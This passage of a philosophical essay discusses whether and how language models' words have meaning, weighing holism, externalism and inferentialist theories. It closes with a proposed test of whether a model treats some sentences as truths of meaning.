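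Dummett can answer that the chain need not run in every direction. If the sentences that matter for "red" contain only words from the same range or a lower one, the chain stops long before it reaches "mortgage". Havlík says only that we can't rule out that the necessary fragment is the whole language, because nobody can say how large the fragment is. That uncertainty is a good reason to ask for evidence about the fragment's size, but it doesn't show that the fragment is the whole language.

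Havlík's own proposal, which he calls semantic fragmentism, is that the unit of meaning is a corpus, a connected body of text. A corpus is large enough when adding text to it does not change what its words and sentences mean. Within it, the meaning of each part depends on its relations to all the others. This resembles local holism, but the fragments are texts, not small groups of related words, and they might be enormous. Havlík presents the idea as a theoretical description, not a procedure for finding such a corpus, but the experiment with Stein and Hemingway shows what a test might look like. By his standard, Stein's novel was nearly large enough for "know" and far too small for "glass", so the amount of text needed seems to vary by word.

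### Meaning from outside the model

On an externalist view, a model's word "sugar" refers to sugar because the model learned it from people who used it to refer to sugar. Changing the model's neurons does not change that history, so the experiments show how the model processes the word, not what it means. Millière and Buckner report that philosophers disagree about whether inheriting reference in this way requires intentions. Saul Kripke, whose theory of names inspired the externalist view, thought that a speaker must intend to use a name for the same thing as the person she got it from. Some philosophers reply that a model's design can take the place of the intention, because it makes the model continue past usage, while others do not think an intention is required.

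Inheritance from earlier speakers is a weaker explanation of what new names refer to. A model can draw a picture with keyboard characters and make up names for the parts of the picture. No earlier speaker used those names for those parts, so something about the model or the conversation must help determine what they refer to. The model's internal structure might therefore matter, at least for words the model introduces.

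Even someone who accepts inferential role as a theory of human meaning may reject step 1 for models. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that language models learn meanings from relations between words, and point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although it is hard to find anything in the world they refer to. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) notes that this approach is most natural for logical words such as "and". Millière and Buckner add that it is unclear whether the statistical patterns a model learns amount to inferential roles or only simulate them. Block's version of the theory also requires the roles to connect perception with action, and a text-only model does not perceive or act in any straightforward sense.

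A normative inferentialist accepts that inferences fix meaning, but she means the inferences that speakers ought to make. If Ann has a fever and concludes that the sugar must be salty, the role of "sugar" in English stays the same. Similarly, ablating part of a model changes what it infers but not what it ought to infer. Step 2 therefore fails, because it treats a change in the model's dispositions as a change in meaning.

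*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa 2024) applies one such theory, Robert Brandom's, to language models. Arai and Tsugawa argue that models learn inferences such as the one from "This is an apple" to "This is a fruit" directly from how people use words, not by applying rules of formal logic. The norms come from people who rate the model's answers during training, and low ratings act as a kind of sanction. If so, a practice that the model shares with people sets the standard of correctness, and the model's circuits show at most how well it has learned to meet that standard. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge some difficulties, including that Brandom's theory is about whole propositions, whereas a model processes continuous vectors.

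Arai and Tsugawa also use language models to answer Fodor and Lepore's objection about brown cows. The objection assumes that "Brown cows are dangerous" is true because of facts about cows, not because of what the words mean. But a model learns this sentence and "All bachelors are unmarried" in the same way, from text that does not mark either as a truth of meaning. They conclude that the objection loses much of its force. If they are right, this helps inferential theories of meaning but not strict molecularism, because Fodor and Lepore used the absence of a line between truths of meaning and truths of fact to argue that a molecularist must count every inference as part of meaning, or none.

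However, a trained model might treat the two sentences differently even though its training text does not label them. The text does not label singular terms or predicates either, yet Arai and Tsugawa accept that models acquire these categories on their own. Researchers could test for a difference using Pacherie's distinction between what a system treats as if it were analytic and what it treats as if it were synthetic. They could give a model reports of harmless brown cows and of married bachelors, and see whether it revises its belief about the cows but rejects or reinterprets the reports about the bachelors. They would still have to show that any difference was not simply due to how often the model had read each sentence.
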